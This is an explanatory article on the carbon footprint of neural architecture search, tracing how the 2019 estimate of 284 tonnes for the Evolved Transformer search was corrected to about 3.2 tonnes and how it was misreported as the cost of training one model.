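# The Carbon Footprint of Neural Architecture Search and the Debate over the Energy Cost of Training Large Models

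## What is neural architecture search, and how is its carbon footprint calculated?

Neural architecture search (NAS) is an automated procedure that proposes, tests and selects designs for a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models and image classifiers. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) traces such procedures back to at least the late 1980s. Such procedures drew wide attention only in 2017, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published a search that had run on hundreds of graphics processors for weeks.

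Running that many processors takes a lot of electricity, and generating electricity usually emits greenhouse gases. The issue drew public attention when Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that a single search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the study of programs that handle human language.) Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), most of them at Google, where the search had run, later recalculated the figure in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* and got a far smaller one. Both groups used essentially the same two formulas, so the dispute is about the inputs.

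### What a search chooses

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs fit the examples. Before training starts, the designer fixes the network's architecture, which is the number of layers, the operation and width of each, and how they connect.

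One example is the Transformer, the design from which most current language models descend. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation. The base version has six layers to encode the source sentence and six to produce the translation. It represents each word or word fragment as 512 numbers, and each attention layer has eight "heads", parallel components that determine how much each word should draw on the others. This version has 65 million weights. The larger version, Transformer (big), uses twice as many numbers per word or fragment and twice as many heads, and has 213 million weights.

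Vaswani and colleagues chose these numbers by experiment rather than deriving them from a theory. They report fourteen variations on the base architecture, and they had to train each one before scoring it on English-to-German translation with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Using one head instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9 points, and using 32 lowered it by 0.4. Cutting the layers from six to two lowered it by 2.1. The published variations are probably a small part of the work, since they credit one team member with evaluating "countless model variants". Manual design is therefore already a search by trial and error, in which a person decides what to try next.

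NAS uses a program to make that decision. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divided the procedure into the three parts that researchers still use to describe it: a search space, a search strategy (the rule for choosing candidates) and a way of estimating how well each candidate performs.

The search space is the set of designs that the program may consider. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) defines a small one, in which the program designs a single "cell", a block that the finished network repeats fifteen times. Each of the cell's six connections can carry one of five operations (one of which deletes the connection), so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. Other spaces are much larger. White and colleagues give 10¹⁸ designs for one popular space and 10³⁵ for another. People still choose the search space, usually basing it on designs that already work, which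 makes a good network easier to find and a really novel one less likely.

The search strategy can simply pick designs at random. An evolutionary strategy keeps a population of networks, copies a good one with a small change, such as an extra layer, then trains the copy and adds it to the population. In reinforcement learning, a controller program generates designs and receives each design's accuracy as its reward. High accuracy makes the controller more likely to generate similar designs.

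### Why evaluation dominates the cost

With $a$ for an architecture, $\mathcal{A}$ for the search space, $w$ for the weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the network's error, White and colleagues write the problem like this:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

The condition on the right describes a complete training job, which finds the weights that minimise a given design's error on the training data. The program can compare designs only after this training, using validation data held out from it. A search that tries a thousand designs this way runs a thousand training jobs, with a little arithmetic between them to choose the next design.

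An experiment by Dong and Yang shows how little arithmetic the search itself needs. They trained all 15,625 of their designs in advance and stored the results, so that a search could look up a candidate's accuracy instead of training it. Random search finished in 0.01 seconds, an evolutionary search in 0.02 and a reinforcement-learning search in 0.12. The slowest method that could use the stored results took 3.59 seconds. Training one of these designs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images, takes about 0.7 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor), according to *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020). That is 2,520 seconds, about 700 times as long as the slowest of those searches.

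The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the searches could use results from shortened training runs of 12 passes over the data instead of 200. But even one shortened run would take about two and a half minutes at the same rate. The stored results also had to be computed in the first place, and training every design once on CIFAR-10 takes roughly 10,900 GPU-hours, at 0.7 GPU-hours each.

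Without such a table, training every candidate from scratch often took thousands of GPU-days in the early searches that Elsken and colleagues reviewed, and *HERCULES* (2026) still describes full training of the candidates as computationally infeasible. Most efforts to reduce the computation have therefore focused on evaluation. One method is to rank the candidates using a proxy task, a smaller or shorter training job, and then fully train only the best few. This helps only if full training would rank the candidates similarly, and Elsken and colleagues warn that the order can change dramatically when the proxy task differs too much from full training.

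Another method is weight sharing. The program trains one large network that contains all the candidates as parts, then tests each part with the weights it already has. This brought searches down to a few GPU-days, although it was unclear in 2018 whether the parts rank in the same order as they would after separate training. Weight sharing also blurs the three-part division, because it combines choosing and evaluating candidates. Evaluation still accounts for most of the computing. Dong and Yang could not look up results for their weight-sharing searches, which took between two and ten hours on one GPU. Even when a language model proposes the designs, GPU time costs more than using the model on most of the tasks in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), though not on the quickest ones.

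### The two formulas

The calculation is the same for a search, for a single training run or for any other computing job. Patterson and colleagues set it out in two steps, electricity first:

$$\text{kWh} = \text{hours} \times \text{processors} \times \text{average watts per processor} \times \text{PUE} \div 1000$$

$$\text{CO}_2\text{e} = \text{kWh} \times \text{carbon intensity}$$

CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect.

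"Hours" here means elapsed time. Developers sometimes publish GPU-hours instead, which are already multiplied by the number of processors, so confusing the two throws the estimate off by a factor equal to that number.

The average power should come from a measurement taken during the job, because it can be higher or lower than the chip's rated power. Google's second-generation TPU, a machine-learning processor, is rated at 280 watts, but Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 208 during the disputed search. OpenAI measured 330 watts per chip while training its language model GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 GPUs rated at 300. A measurement can exceed the rating because it covers the whole system, including memory, fans and the host computer, while the rating covers only the chip.

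Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Strubell and colleagues used an average PUE of 1.58, which means that every 100 watts of computing needs another 58 watts, mainly for cooling. Google's data centre in Iowa had a PUE of 1.11 in late 2020.

Carbon intensity is the amount of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and it depends on what the local power stations burn. Patterson and colleagues used a US average of 0.429 kilograms. The figure was 0.545 for Google's data centre in Taiwan and 0.201 for the one in North Carolina when Google trained particular models there.

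Companies complicate this last input by buying clean electricity. Gross emissions use the carbon intensity of the local grid, while net emissions subtract the clean electricity the company has bought. In December 2020 the Iowa grid emitted 0.478 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and Google's wind contracts brought its net figure down to 0.080. Google used a fairly strict rule that counts only clean electricity bought on the same local grid and in the same hour. Conventional accounting is looser and lets a company offset a megawatt-hour used in Georgia in July with one bought in Montana in November. A net figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it. Even under the strict rule, the electricity comes from a shared grid, so Patterson and colleagues grant that nobody can show Google used the very electricity it paid for, though they think the overall effect is the same.

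Neither formula covers embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware. Including them would require estimating the emissions from manufacturing each chip and server, then assigning the job a share based on how much of the equipment's working life it uses. Strubell and colleagues count only electricity, and Patterson and colleagues state that they leave out manufacturing and recycling.

### One training run, two results

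Vaswani and colleagues trained Transformer (big) on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs for 3.5 days, or 84 hours. Strubell and colleagues took the chips and the hours from that paper and put the power at 1,515 watts for all eight GPUs together with the main processors and memory. As this is already a total, there is no need to multiply by the number of chips:

$$1{,}515 \text{ W} \times 84 \text{ h} \times 1.58 \div 1000 = 201 \text{ kWh}$$

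$$201 \text{ kWh} \times 0.954 \text{ lb per kWh} = 192 \text{ lb of CO}_2\text{e}$$

That is 87 kilograms. Spread over the eight chips, the power comes to 189 watts each.

Patterson and colleagues did the same calculation for the same run and got 316 kilowatt-hours and 136 kilograms. They used the same eight chips and 84 hours, and an almost identical PUE of 1.59. Nearly all of the difference comes from the power, which they measured at 296 watts per chip. Their measurement covered everything in the rack, including network switches, fans and power supplies, whereas the first estimate covered only the GPUs, main processors and memory.

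Two careful groups disagreed by 57 per cent about the electricity for one well-documented run, almost entirely because of one input. The wider boundary probably explains a large part of the gap, but Patterson and colleagues also mention that the two groups ran different software on different host computers, and that the first group's tool may have sampled the power too rarely. Strubell and colleagues also sampled power on a single Titan X, another Nvidia card, and not on P100s. How much each of these differences contributed is unknown.

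The other inputs can change the result further. The table gives both estimates for the original run, followed by Patterson and colleagues' calculations for training the same model in Google's Iowa data centre, one using P100s and one using TPUs.

| Transformer (big) | Watts per chip | Hours | PUE | kWh | Gross CO2e (kg) | Net CO2e (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 P100s, average data centre (Strubell and colleagues) | 189 | 84 | 1.58 | 201 | 87 | – |
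| 8 P100s, average US data centre (Patterson and colleagues) | 296 | 84 | 1.59 | 316 | 136 | – |
| 8 P100s, Google Iowa | 296 | 84 | 1.11 | 221 | 106 | 18 |
| 8 second-generation TPUs, Google Iowa | 229 | 19 | 1.11 | 40 | 19 | 3 |

The Iowa grid is dirtier than the US average, but gross emissions are lower there because the data centre wastes less electricity. Using TPUs cuts emissions much more, mainly because they finish in under a quarter of the time. Emissions fall from 136 kilograms in an average US data centre to 3 kilograms net in Iowa, a factor of more than 40, with no change to the architecture.

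### The inputs that outsiders lack

Anyone could attempt this calculation for Transformer (big), because its developers had published the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours. Most developers publish less. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, examined 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and counted how many came with each input:

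| Input | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Type of GPU | 18.25% |
| Number of devices | 7.91% |
| Running time | 3.42% |
| Region of training | 1.03% |
| Electricity used | 0.29% (15 models) |
| Carbon intensity of the grid | 0.10% (5 models) |

Data on PUE were so scarce that Wang and colleagues assumed a single value for every model.

When the training hours are missing, an outsider can estimate the energy use from the number of arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word or word fragment in the training data. Dividing the total by the number of operations one chip performs per second gives the total chip-time, and multiplying that by the chip's power gives the energy. The number of chips doesn't affect the estimate, because half as many would run for twice as long.

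The chip's actual speed is the least reliable part of the estimate. While training GPT-3, each V100 performed 24.6 trillion operations per second, against a theoretical peak of 125 trillion. An outsider who relied on the peak speed and the rated 300 watts would have underestimated the energy by a factor of five to six. Wang and colleagues correct for this inefficiency, but they had to assume the size of the correction too, because developers rarely publish the data needed to calculate it.

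They also restrict their estimates to the final training run, which produces the released model, because developers often do not disclose the experiments and tuning that came before it. Estimates for a search cannot be restricted this way, because the trial runs are what is being measured. An outsider therefore needs to know how many candidates the program trained, how large they were, how long each one ran and whether they shared weights.

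## Why was the best-known estimate 88 times too high?

Google researchers ran the search behind the 284-tonne figure to find a better Transformer, and they published the number of training steps it took. Strubell and colleagues used that number correctly but overestimated the computing in each step, assuming that eight chips were training a large network when one chip was training a smaller one. That mistake made the estimate almost 19 times too high. The rest of the factor of 88 arose because they calculated emissions for graphics processors in an average American data centre, whereas Google had used its own more efficient chips in a more efficient building.

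A separate misunderstanding made the figure famous. Journalists and other researchers treated the estimated emissions from a whole search as the emissions from training one model, and some still do.

### The search for the Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a search for a network that would translate better than the Transformer at about the same size. The search space covers two cells, one for the half of the network that reads the source sentence and one for the half that writes the translation. For each of the 14 blocks in the two cells, the program chooses which earlier outputs to use, which operations to apply and how wide the block's outputs are. It also chooses how many times each cell repeats. This allows about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ networks, although the researchers ruled some of them out.

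The search used an evolutionary algorithm with a population of 100 networks. To make each new network, the program drew 30 networks from the population, copied the design of the best one, and gave every entry in the copy a 2.5 per cent chance of changing at random. After training, the new network replaced the worst of another sample of 30. The best network was the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a network predicts the correct translation of sentences held back from training.

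So and colleagues put the Transformer into the starting population instead of beginning with random designs. In a smaller trial, searches that began this way found networks with an average perplexity of 4.50, against 4.75 for the Transformer. Searches that began with random designs reached only 5.23 after 6,000 candidates, which was still worse than the Transformer.

As usual, most of the computation went into evaluating the candidates. Training the base version of the Transformer to its best performance on the English-to-German data took 300,000 steps, each processing one batch of text, or ten hours on one second-generation TPU. An earlier evolutionary search for image classifiers had saved time by testing its candidates on CIFAR-10, which took about two hours each. To find a similar shortcut for translation, So and colleagues tried using a fraction of the data and several forms of aggressive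 early stopping, but none of these predicted well enough how a candidate would perform on the full task.

They therefore based training time on each candidate's performance. In the main search, every candidate first trained for 60,000 steps. After 5,000 candidates, the program calculated the population's average fitness and set it as a hurdle. From then on, a candidate that beat that average trained for another 60,000 steps. After 5,000 more candidates, the program added a second hurdle, and candidates that cleared both trained for a further 120,000 steps, for a total of 240,000. Google's blog post about the search, *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019), says the purpose was to stop evaluating "flagrantly bad" models early.

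The program tried 15,000 candidates, and more than 13,000 of them did not pass the first hurdle. The search took 979 million training steps in total, compared with the 3.6 billion needed to train every candidate for the full 240,000 steps. Candidates therefore trained for an average of about 65,000 steps, or a little over two hours on one TPU. Afterwards the researchers trained the best 20 for the full 300,000 steps and named the winner the Evolved Transformer.

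### How the estimate reached 284 tonnes

So and colleagues did not report the energy or emissions of their search, so Strubell and colleagues had to reconstruct them from the number of steps. They took the time per step from the published training of Transformer (big), which ran for 300,000 steps in 84 hours on eight P100s. That is 0.00028 hours per step. They also needed the emissions from running one chip for an hour. At 189 watts per chip, a PUE of 1.58 and 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, this comes to 0.28553 pounds. Patterson and colleagues set out the resulting calculation like this:

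$$8 \text{ chips} \times 979{,}000{,}000 \text{ steps} \times 0.00028 \text{ h} \times 0.28553 \text{ lb} \approx 626{,}155 \text{ lb}$$

The estimate was 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, from about 656,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It in effect treats the search as 3,263 complete trainings of Transformer (big), because the search's 979 million training steps are 3,263 times 300,000.

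But a training step takes longer in a larger network, and a larger batch needs more chips to finish in the same time. Transformer (big) trained on batches of 32,768 tokens (words or word fragments), divided among eight chips. The candidates in the search were about the size of the base Transformer, with roughly 64 million weights, compared with 213 million in Transformer (big). Each candidate trained on a single chip, with 4,096 tokens in a batch.

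The paper on the Evolved Transformer contained all of this, but in several places. The size of the candidates appears in the explanation of the hurdles, the number of tokens per chip in the description of the data, and the number of chips per candidate in the search settings. Patterson and colleagues, who include all three of the paper's authors, agree that the necessary information was scattered.

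The 2019 paper's wording may also have misled readers. So and colleagues wrote that they had searched "directly" on the demanding translation task and had found no adequate proxy task. Patterson and colleagues explained in 2021 that the search had used a small proxy task. The statements are compatible only because "proxy task" meant less data or much shorter training in the first paper and a smaller network and batch size in the second. Someone who read only the earlier statement could reasonably have assumed that the candidates were full-sized.

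Still, Strubell and colleagues had a clue in their own table of results. One row lists the search as taking 274,120 hours on eight P100s, or about 2.2 million GPU-hours, and another lists it as taking 32,623 hours on a single TPU. They based the TPU row on the ten hours the base model needs for 300,000 steps (the exact product is 32,633 hours) and the GPU row on the 84 hours the big model needs. The rows therefore describe different jobs. If they described the same one, a TPU would have to be 67 times as fast as a P100. When Patterson and colleagues measured both chips, the TPU was only 4.3 times as fast on Transformer (big) and 5.2 times as fast on a version of the Evolved Transformer.

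The prices differ just as much. Renting the hardware would have cost between $943,000 and $3.2 million according to the GPU row, and between $44,000 and $147,000 according to the TPU row. Strubell and colleagues criticised the search for gaining 0.1 BLEU points at a cost of "at least $150k", which is close to the top of the TPU range. They had found no public figures for the TPU's power, so they could not use that row to estimate emissions. Their carbon figure therefore assumed far too much computing, even though the price they discussed was based on roughly the right amount.

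### From 284 tonnes to 3.2

Patterson and colleagues began by correcting the size of the job, keeping the P100s and the average data centre. The base Transformer had taken 12 hours for 100,000 steps on eight P100s, or 0.00012 hours per step, which is 2.33 times less than the big version. Using one chip per candidate instead of eight reduces the total by another factor of eight:

$$1 \text{ chip} \times 979{,}000{,}000 \text{ steps} \times 0.00012 \text{ h} \times 0.28553 \text{ lb} \approx 33{,}544 \text{ lb}$$

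This is 15.2 tonnes, 18.7 times less than the original estimate. It is the answer to Strubell and colleagues' question of how much the search would emit on common hardware in an average American data centre.

The remaining changes concern the hardware and data centre Google actually used. The search needed 32,633 chip-hours on TPUs instead of about 117,500 on P100s. Each TPU used slightly more power than the original estimate gave for a P100 (208 watts against 189), but the search took so many fewer chip-hours that its electricity use fell by a factor of 3.3. The data centre, in Georgia, had a PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58. The local grid made almost no difference because it emitted 0.431 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and the American average in the original estimate works out at 0.433.

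The table shows the effect of each change in turn. The 122 and 4.6 tonnes are intermediate results calculated from the published inputs.

| Change | Estimate divided by | CO2e (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 284 |
| Base version of the network instead of the big one | 2.33 | 122 |
| One chip per candidate instead of eight | 8 | 15.2 |
| Second-generation TPUs instead of P100s | 3.3 | 4.6 |
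| Google's Georgia data centre instead of an average one | 1.4 | 3.2 |

On this calculation, the search used 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity. The 3.2 tonnes it emitted are about the same as the emissions from three passengers flying from San Francisco to New York and back. In the original paper, the estimate was equal to the lifetime emissions of five cars, at 126,000 pounds per car. The new figure is about 6 per cent of one car's lifetime emissions.

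The result does not depend on how one counts Google's purchases of clean electricity, because gross and net emissions were the same for this data centre in December 2018, when the search ran. Patterson and colleagues also calculate that if Google repeated the search in Iowa and subtracted its wind power, emissions would fall to 0.6 tonnes, 476 times less than the original estimate. The 476 figure compares two hypothetical searches and has little to do with the mistake made in 2019.

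### Testing the correction

Most of the people who made the correction worked for Google, and three of them had run the search, so they had an obvious interest in a low figure. They also had power measurements and data-centre records that outsiders lacked, so probably nobody else could have made the correction. They thank Emma Strubell for several suggestions about the paper's ideas and organisation, including adding data on five larger models. Strubell evidently knew of their work, but may not have agreed with every number in it.

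The largest part of the correction, a factor of 18.7, follows from the speeds in the original Transformer paper and the settings in the Evolved Transformer paper, both public by 2019. Only the step from 15.2 tonnes to 3.2 depends on measurements Google reported later.

Even pessimistic assumptions change little. If each TPU had drawn its full rated power of 280 watts instead of the measured 208, the search would have emitted 4.3 tonnes. The number of chips is also slightly uncertain. Patterson and colleagues list 200 chips running for 6.8 days, while So and colleagues give 270 for the main search and 200 for their smaller ones. This difference may not affect the emissions, because 270 chips could have done the same work in about five days. If 270 really ran for 6.8 days, the search would again have emitted about 4.3 tonnes. With both assumptions, the figure rises to 5.8 tonnes, and the original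 estimate would still be about 49 times too high.

The figure of 32,633 TPU-hours is also uncertain. It is exactly what 979 million steps would take at ten hours per 300,000 steps, so it appears to have been calculated rather than read from a log. If so, it assumes that the average candidate trained as fast as the standard Transformer. Some altered designs must have been slower and others faster, although the researchers kept the number of weights within a set range, which limits the variation in speed.

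A larger problem affects the 15.2 tonnes. To isolate the mistake about the size of the job, Patterson and colleagues kept the original figure of 189 watts per P100. Their own measurements were much higher, averaging 271 watts over three workloads that included this search. Putting that power into their formula gives:

$$117{,}480 \text{ h} \times 271 \text{ W} \times 1.58 \div 1000 \approx 50{,}300 \text{ kWh}$$

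At 0.433 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, this is about 22 tonnes. They did not publish this result, but it follows from their inputs and is probably the better estimate of what the search would have emitted on P100s in an average data centre. The original estimate was about 13 times too high for that setting, not 18.7, because Strubell and colleagues underestimated the power of the chips, which partly offset their large overestimate of the computing. With 271 watts, their method would have given more than 400 tonnes.

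The factor of 88 combines a mistake with a difference in what the two groups were estimating. Strubell and colleagues labelled the hardware in their table as P100s and stated that they were using averages for the data centre and the grid. That was a reasonable choice for estimating the emissions such methods might produce for a typical user, and they had no power data for the real setting. But many readers took the result as the amount that Google's search had emitted, and as an estimate of that amount it was about 88 times too high. Patterson and colleagues also make this distinction, giving a factor of 18.7 for an average organisation and 88 for an efficient one like Google.

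Both estimates also leave out a good deal of computing, because they count only the 979 million steps of the main search. Before that search, So and colleagues compared six search methods, running each one three times. Each of these 18 trials took up to about 446 million steps, for a total of up to 8 billion, or eight times the main search. At the same emissions per step, the trials could have added as much as 26 tonnes of emissions. The estimates also omit the preliminary tests of proxy tasks and the many later training runs that compared the finished design with the Transformer.

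The 3.2 tonnes cover one successful search, not the whole research project behind it. Including the 18 trials would bring the total to about 29 tonnes, which is nine times the corrected figure but only a tenth of the original.

### How a search became "a single AI model"

The confusion between searching and training began with the 2019 paper. On its first page, Strubell and colleagues compared emissions from computing with those from familiar sources in a small table. One half lists a passenger's flight, a year of an average human life and the lifetime of a car, which is 126,000 pounds including fuel. The other half, headed "Training one model (GPU)", lists 192 pounds for Transformer (big) and, directly below, 626,155 pounds for the same model "w/ neural architecture search". The last figure is almost exactly five times the car's.

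Specialists could see that the last line described thousands of training runs, but because of the heading, other readers could easily mistake it for a single run. The body of the paper does discuss the search separately, as it does the authors' own six-month project of developing a model by hand.

According to *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), a co-author of the 2019 paper then publicised it with a tweet that showed the table. Many people shared the tweet, and news outlets including *Forbes* picked up the story. Strubell co-wrote the 2025 paper, so this account is partly first-hand.

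MIT Technology Review covered the study in 2019 under a headline that began "Training a single AI model can emit as much carbon as five cars". The article's opening also gives 626,000 pounds as the emissions from "the process" of training large models. Further down, it explains that architecture search caused the extraordinarily high emissions, and that without the search, the model with the highest emissions in the study was BERT, a language model from Google, at roughly 1,400 pounds. That is about 1 per cent of a car's lifetime emissions. Readers who finished the article could have worked out that the headline was wrong, but the headline reached many more people.

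The article also described the study as a "life cycle assessment" and noted that the car's emissions included its manufacture. The computing figure covered only electricity, which made computing's emissions look lower relative to the car's, although the missing emissions were surely small compared with the overestimate.

Researchers then repeated the mistake in their own publications. Patterson's lecture slides, *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning* (2022), give two examples. According to the slides, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, by Thompson and colleagues (2020), claimed that training the Evolved Transformer took two million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars. The two million hours match the GPU row in the 2019 table if the hours listed there are multiplied by eight, the number of chips. The slides also cite a 2021 review of the climate impact of information technology,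 by Freitag and colleagues, for the claim that training the model emitted as much as five cars.

Patterson and colleagues explain the difference with an analogy to light bulbs. Searching for an architecture is like using a supercomputer to design an efficient LED bulb, training a model is like manufacturing one bulb, and answering users' requests is like switching it on at home. It would be a mistake to add the energy used for the design work to the footprint of every bulb. Likewise, developers usually run a search once for a given kind of problem and search space. Others can then train the resulting architecture without repeating the search, possibly using less energy than they otherwise would.

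### How much more a search uses than one training run

In *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, Patterson (2022) compared the search with a single training of the model it found. The training takes 120 hours on second-generation TPUs, costs $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms of CO2e. The search emitted 3,223 kilograms, about 1,300 times as much. Anyone who mistakes the original estimate of 284,019 kilograms for the emissions from training the model overstates them by a factor of about 120,000.

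These ratios are larger than they should be. The 2.4 kilograms are a net figure for Google's data centre in Iowa, after subtracting the wind power that the company buys there. The 3,223 kilograms come from Georgia in 2018, where there was nothing to subtract. The earlier calculation by Patterson and colleagues also gives the gross emissions of the training run, 14.3 kilograms, which allows a fairer comparison:

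| | The search | One training of the model found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU-hours | 32,633 | 120 | 270 |
| Electricity (kWh) | 7,500 | 30 | 250 |
| Gross CO2e (kg) | 3,223 | 14.3 | 225 |
| Net CO2e (kg) | 3,223 | 2.4 | 1,340 |

The search used about 250 times as much electricity as one training run, so most of the 1,300-fold difference in emissions comes from computing, but a factor of about six comes from counting wind power for only one of them. Using gross emissions for both reduces the error of confusing the search with a training run from a factor of 120,000 to about 20,000.

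The same choice affects a broader claim by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, that published estimates of emissions have been 100 to 100,000 times too high. The ends of that range are close to the 88 for the search itself and the 120,000 for mistaking the search for a training run. They also complain that overestimates have led to alarming extrapolations, such as a prediction that training one future model would emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

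### The claim after the correction

The correction appeared in 2021, but it did not replace the original number. According to Patterson, other publications had cited the 2019 paper about 1,500 times by September 2022. He complained that there is no good way to amend published papers with faulty numbers, and suggested that researchers check such estimates with the people who did the original work before publishing them. That would probably have caught this error, since So and colleagues knew how large their candidate models were.

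The figure was still in use three years after the correction, even among specialists in architecture search. *CE-NAS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for reducing the emissions of a search by doing the most energy-intensive work when the electricity is cleanest. To explain why this matters, it states that a single search can emit as much carbon as five cars, and repeats the figure of 626,155 pounds. It at least attributes the emissions to a search and not to training. But it gives the computing as 274,120 GPU-hours, when the original figure was 274,120 hours on eight GPUs. This reduces the computing to an eighth of the amount in the source but leaves the emissions unchanged.

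They make the same mistake with another well-known search, which used 800 GPUs for 28 days. They call this 22,400 GPU-hours, but 800 times 28 gives GPU-days, so the number of GPU-hours is 24 times larger. Their method may still work well, but these errors show how easily such figures change as one paper copies them from another.

The press still presents the estimate as a figure for training. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles that came up in a Google News search for "ChatGPT energy consumption" in April 2025, almost six years after the original paper. Nine of them repeated the claim that training a large language model emits as much as five cars in their lifetimes. Because the search terms concerned the energy of using a chatbot, the sample is weak evidence of how common the claim is in reporting on training.

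Luccioni and colleagues call this use of the number misleading. They point out that the 2019 paper also reported training runs that emitted as little as 26 pounds, and that developers run large searches far less often than they train models. But they correct only the interpretation and repeat 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) as what the search could emit on typical hardware with average American electricity. They don't mention that the calculation was based on the wrong network and too many chips. Under the same conditions, the correct figure is between 15 and 22 tonnes. The omission is odd because they cite the 2021 paper by Patterson and colleagues for its estimates of other models, and because their own article is about how faulty environmental figures spread.

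More importantly, they note that training a leading language model now usually does emit more than five cars. Google reported 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma family of models, more than four times the 2019 estimate, and Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, about 40 times as much. These totals cover several models each, but some single models have also exceeded five cars. Patterson and colleagues put the training of GPT-3, in 2020, at 552 tonnes, or nearly ten cars.

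## How much computing do different search methods need?

The 2016 search that made the method famous used at least 11,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for 24 hours). Two years later, researchers could run a search on one processor in less than a day, mostly because they no longer trained every candidate separately. But the newer methods rank the candidates less reliably, and the published figures leave out much of the work around a search.

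### Training every candidate

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small neural network, called the controller, to design image classifiers for CIFAR-10. For each layer, the controller chose the size and number of the filters (small grids of weights that slide over the image) and which earlier layers to connect to. The program trained each network for 50 passes over 45,000 images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The search tried 12,800 networks in all, training 800 at a time, each on its own GPU. The best design, after some tuning and widening, misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test images, compared with 3.74 per cent for a similar network designed by hand.

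Zoph and Le did not publish how long this took, and later papers disagree. White and colleagues give two weeks. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) gives 21 to 28 days, and *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) gives 28 days on Nvidia K40s. With 800 GPUs, that is between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days, or 21 to 42 hours per candidate. A footnote in the 2017 paper mislabels the higher total as "GPU-hours", and Zhao and colleagues probably copied the mistake from there in 2024.

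Zoph and colleagues reduced the computing a search needs by making each candidate quicker to train. The controller designed only two small cells, one that keeps the image the same size and one that halves it, and people decided how to stack them. A cell found on CIFAR-10's tiny images could then be used in a much larger network for ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs. During the search, the candidates were short stacks of cells that trained for only 20 passes through the data. The search tried 20,000 candidates on 500 P100 GPUs in four days, which is 2,000 GPU-days, or 2.4 GPU-hours per candidate. The researchers then trained the best 250 fully before choosing a winner. The winner, NASNet-A, matched the best ImageNet accuracy known at the time.

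Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used evolution to search the same kind of cells. Their program made new networks much as the Evolved Transformer search later did, but each new network replaced the oldest one in the population instead of a poor one. When a program removes poor networks, one that scored well by luck can stay for the whole search and produce many copies. Removing the oldest means that a design survives only if it does well each time the program retrains it. One search trained 20,000 candidates on 450 K40 GPUs in about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days, and produced AmoebaNet-A.

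### Sharing one set of weights

These searches trained each candidate for hours, recorded its accuracy and threw away its weights. Pham and colleagues proposed keeping the weights in one network shared by all candidates. Their method, ENAS, alternates between two phases. In the first, the controller selects a candidate for each small batch of images, and training updates only the weights that candidate uses. In the second, the weights stay fixed, and training updates the controller based on the accuracy of different candidates on small batches of validation images. At the end, the controller generates several designs, and the researchers train only the highest-scoring one from scratch.

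A search for cells took 0.45 days on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. The network it found misclassified 2.89 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images, compared with 2.65 per cent for NASNet-A.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, also shared weights but did without the controller. In their method, each connection in a cell carries out all the available operations at once and adds up the results in adjustable proportions:

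$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\, o(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of operations, and a larger $\alpha_o$ gives operation $o$ a larger share of the output. The $\alpha_o$ values vary continuously, so the program can improve them by gradient descent, the method of small corrections that also trains the weights. It alternates between a step that changes the proportions to reduce the validation error and a step that changes the weights to reduce the training error. Evaluating each change to the proportions exactly would require retraining all the weights, so DARTS estimates the effect of retraining from a single training step. When the search ends, the program keeps the operations with the largest shares and deletes the rest.

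One run of the search took a day on a GTX 1080 Ti. Liu and colleagues ran it four times from different random starting points and reported the total, 4 GPU-days. A simpler version that skips even the single training step took 1.5 GPU-days for four runs, but its networks misclassified 3.00 per cent of the test images instead of 2.76 per cent.

### How reliable the shared weights are

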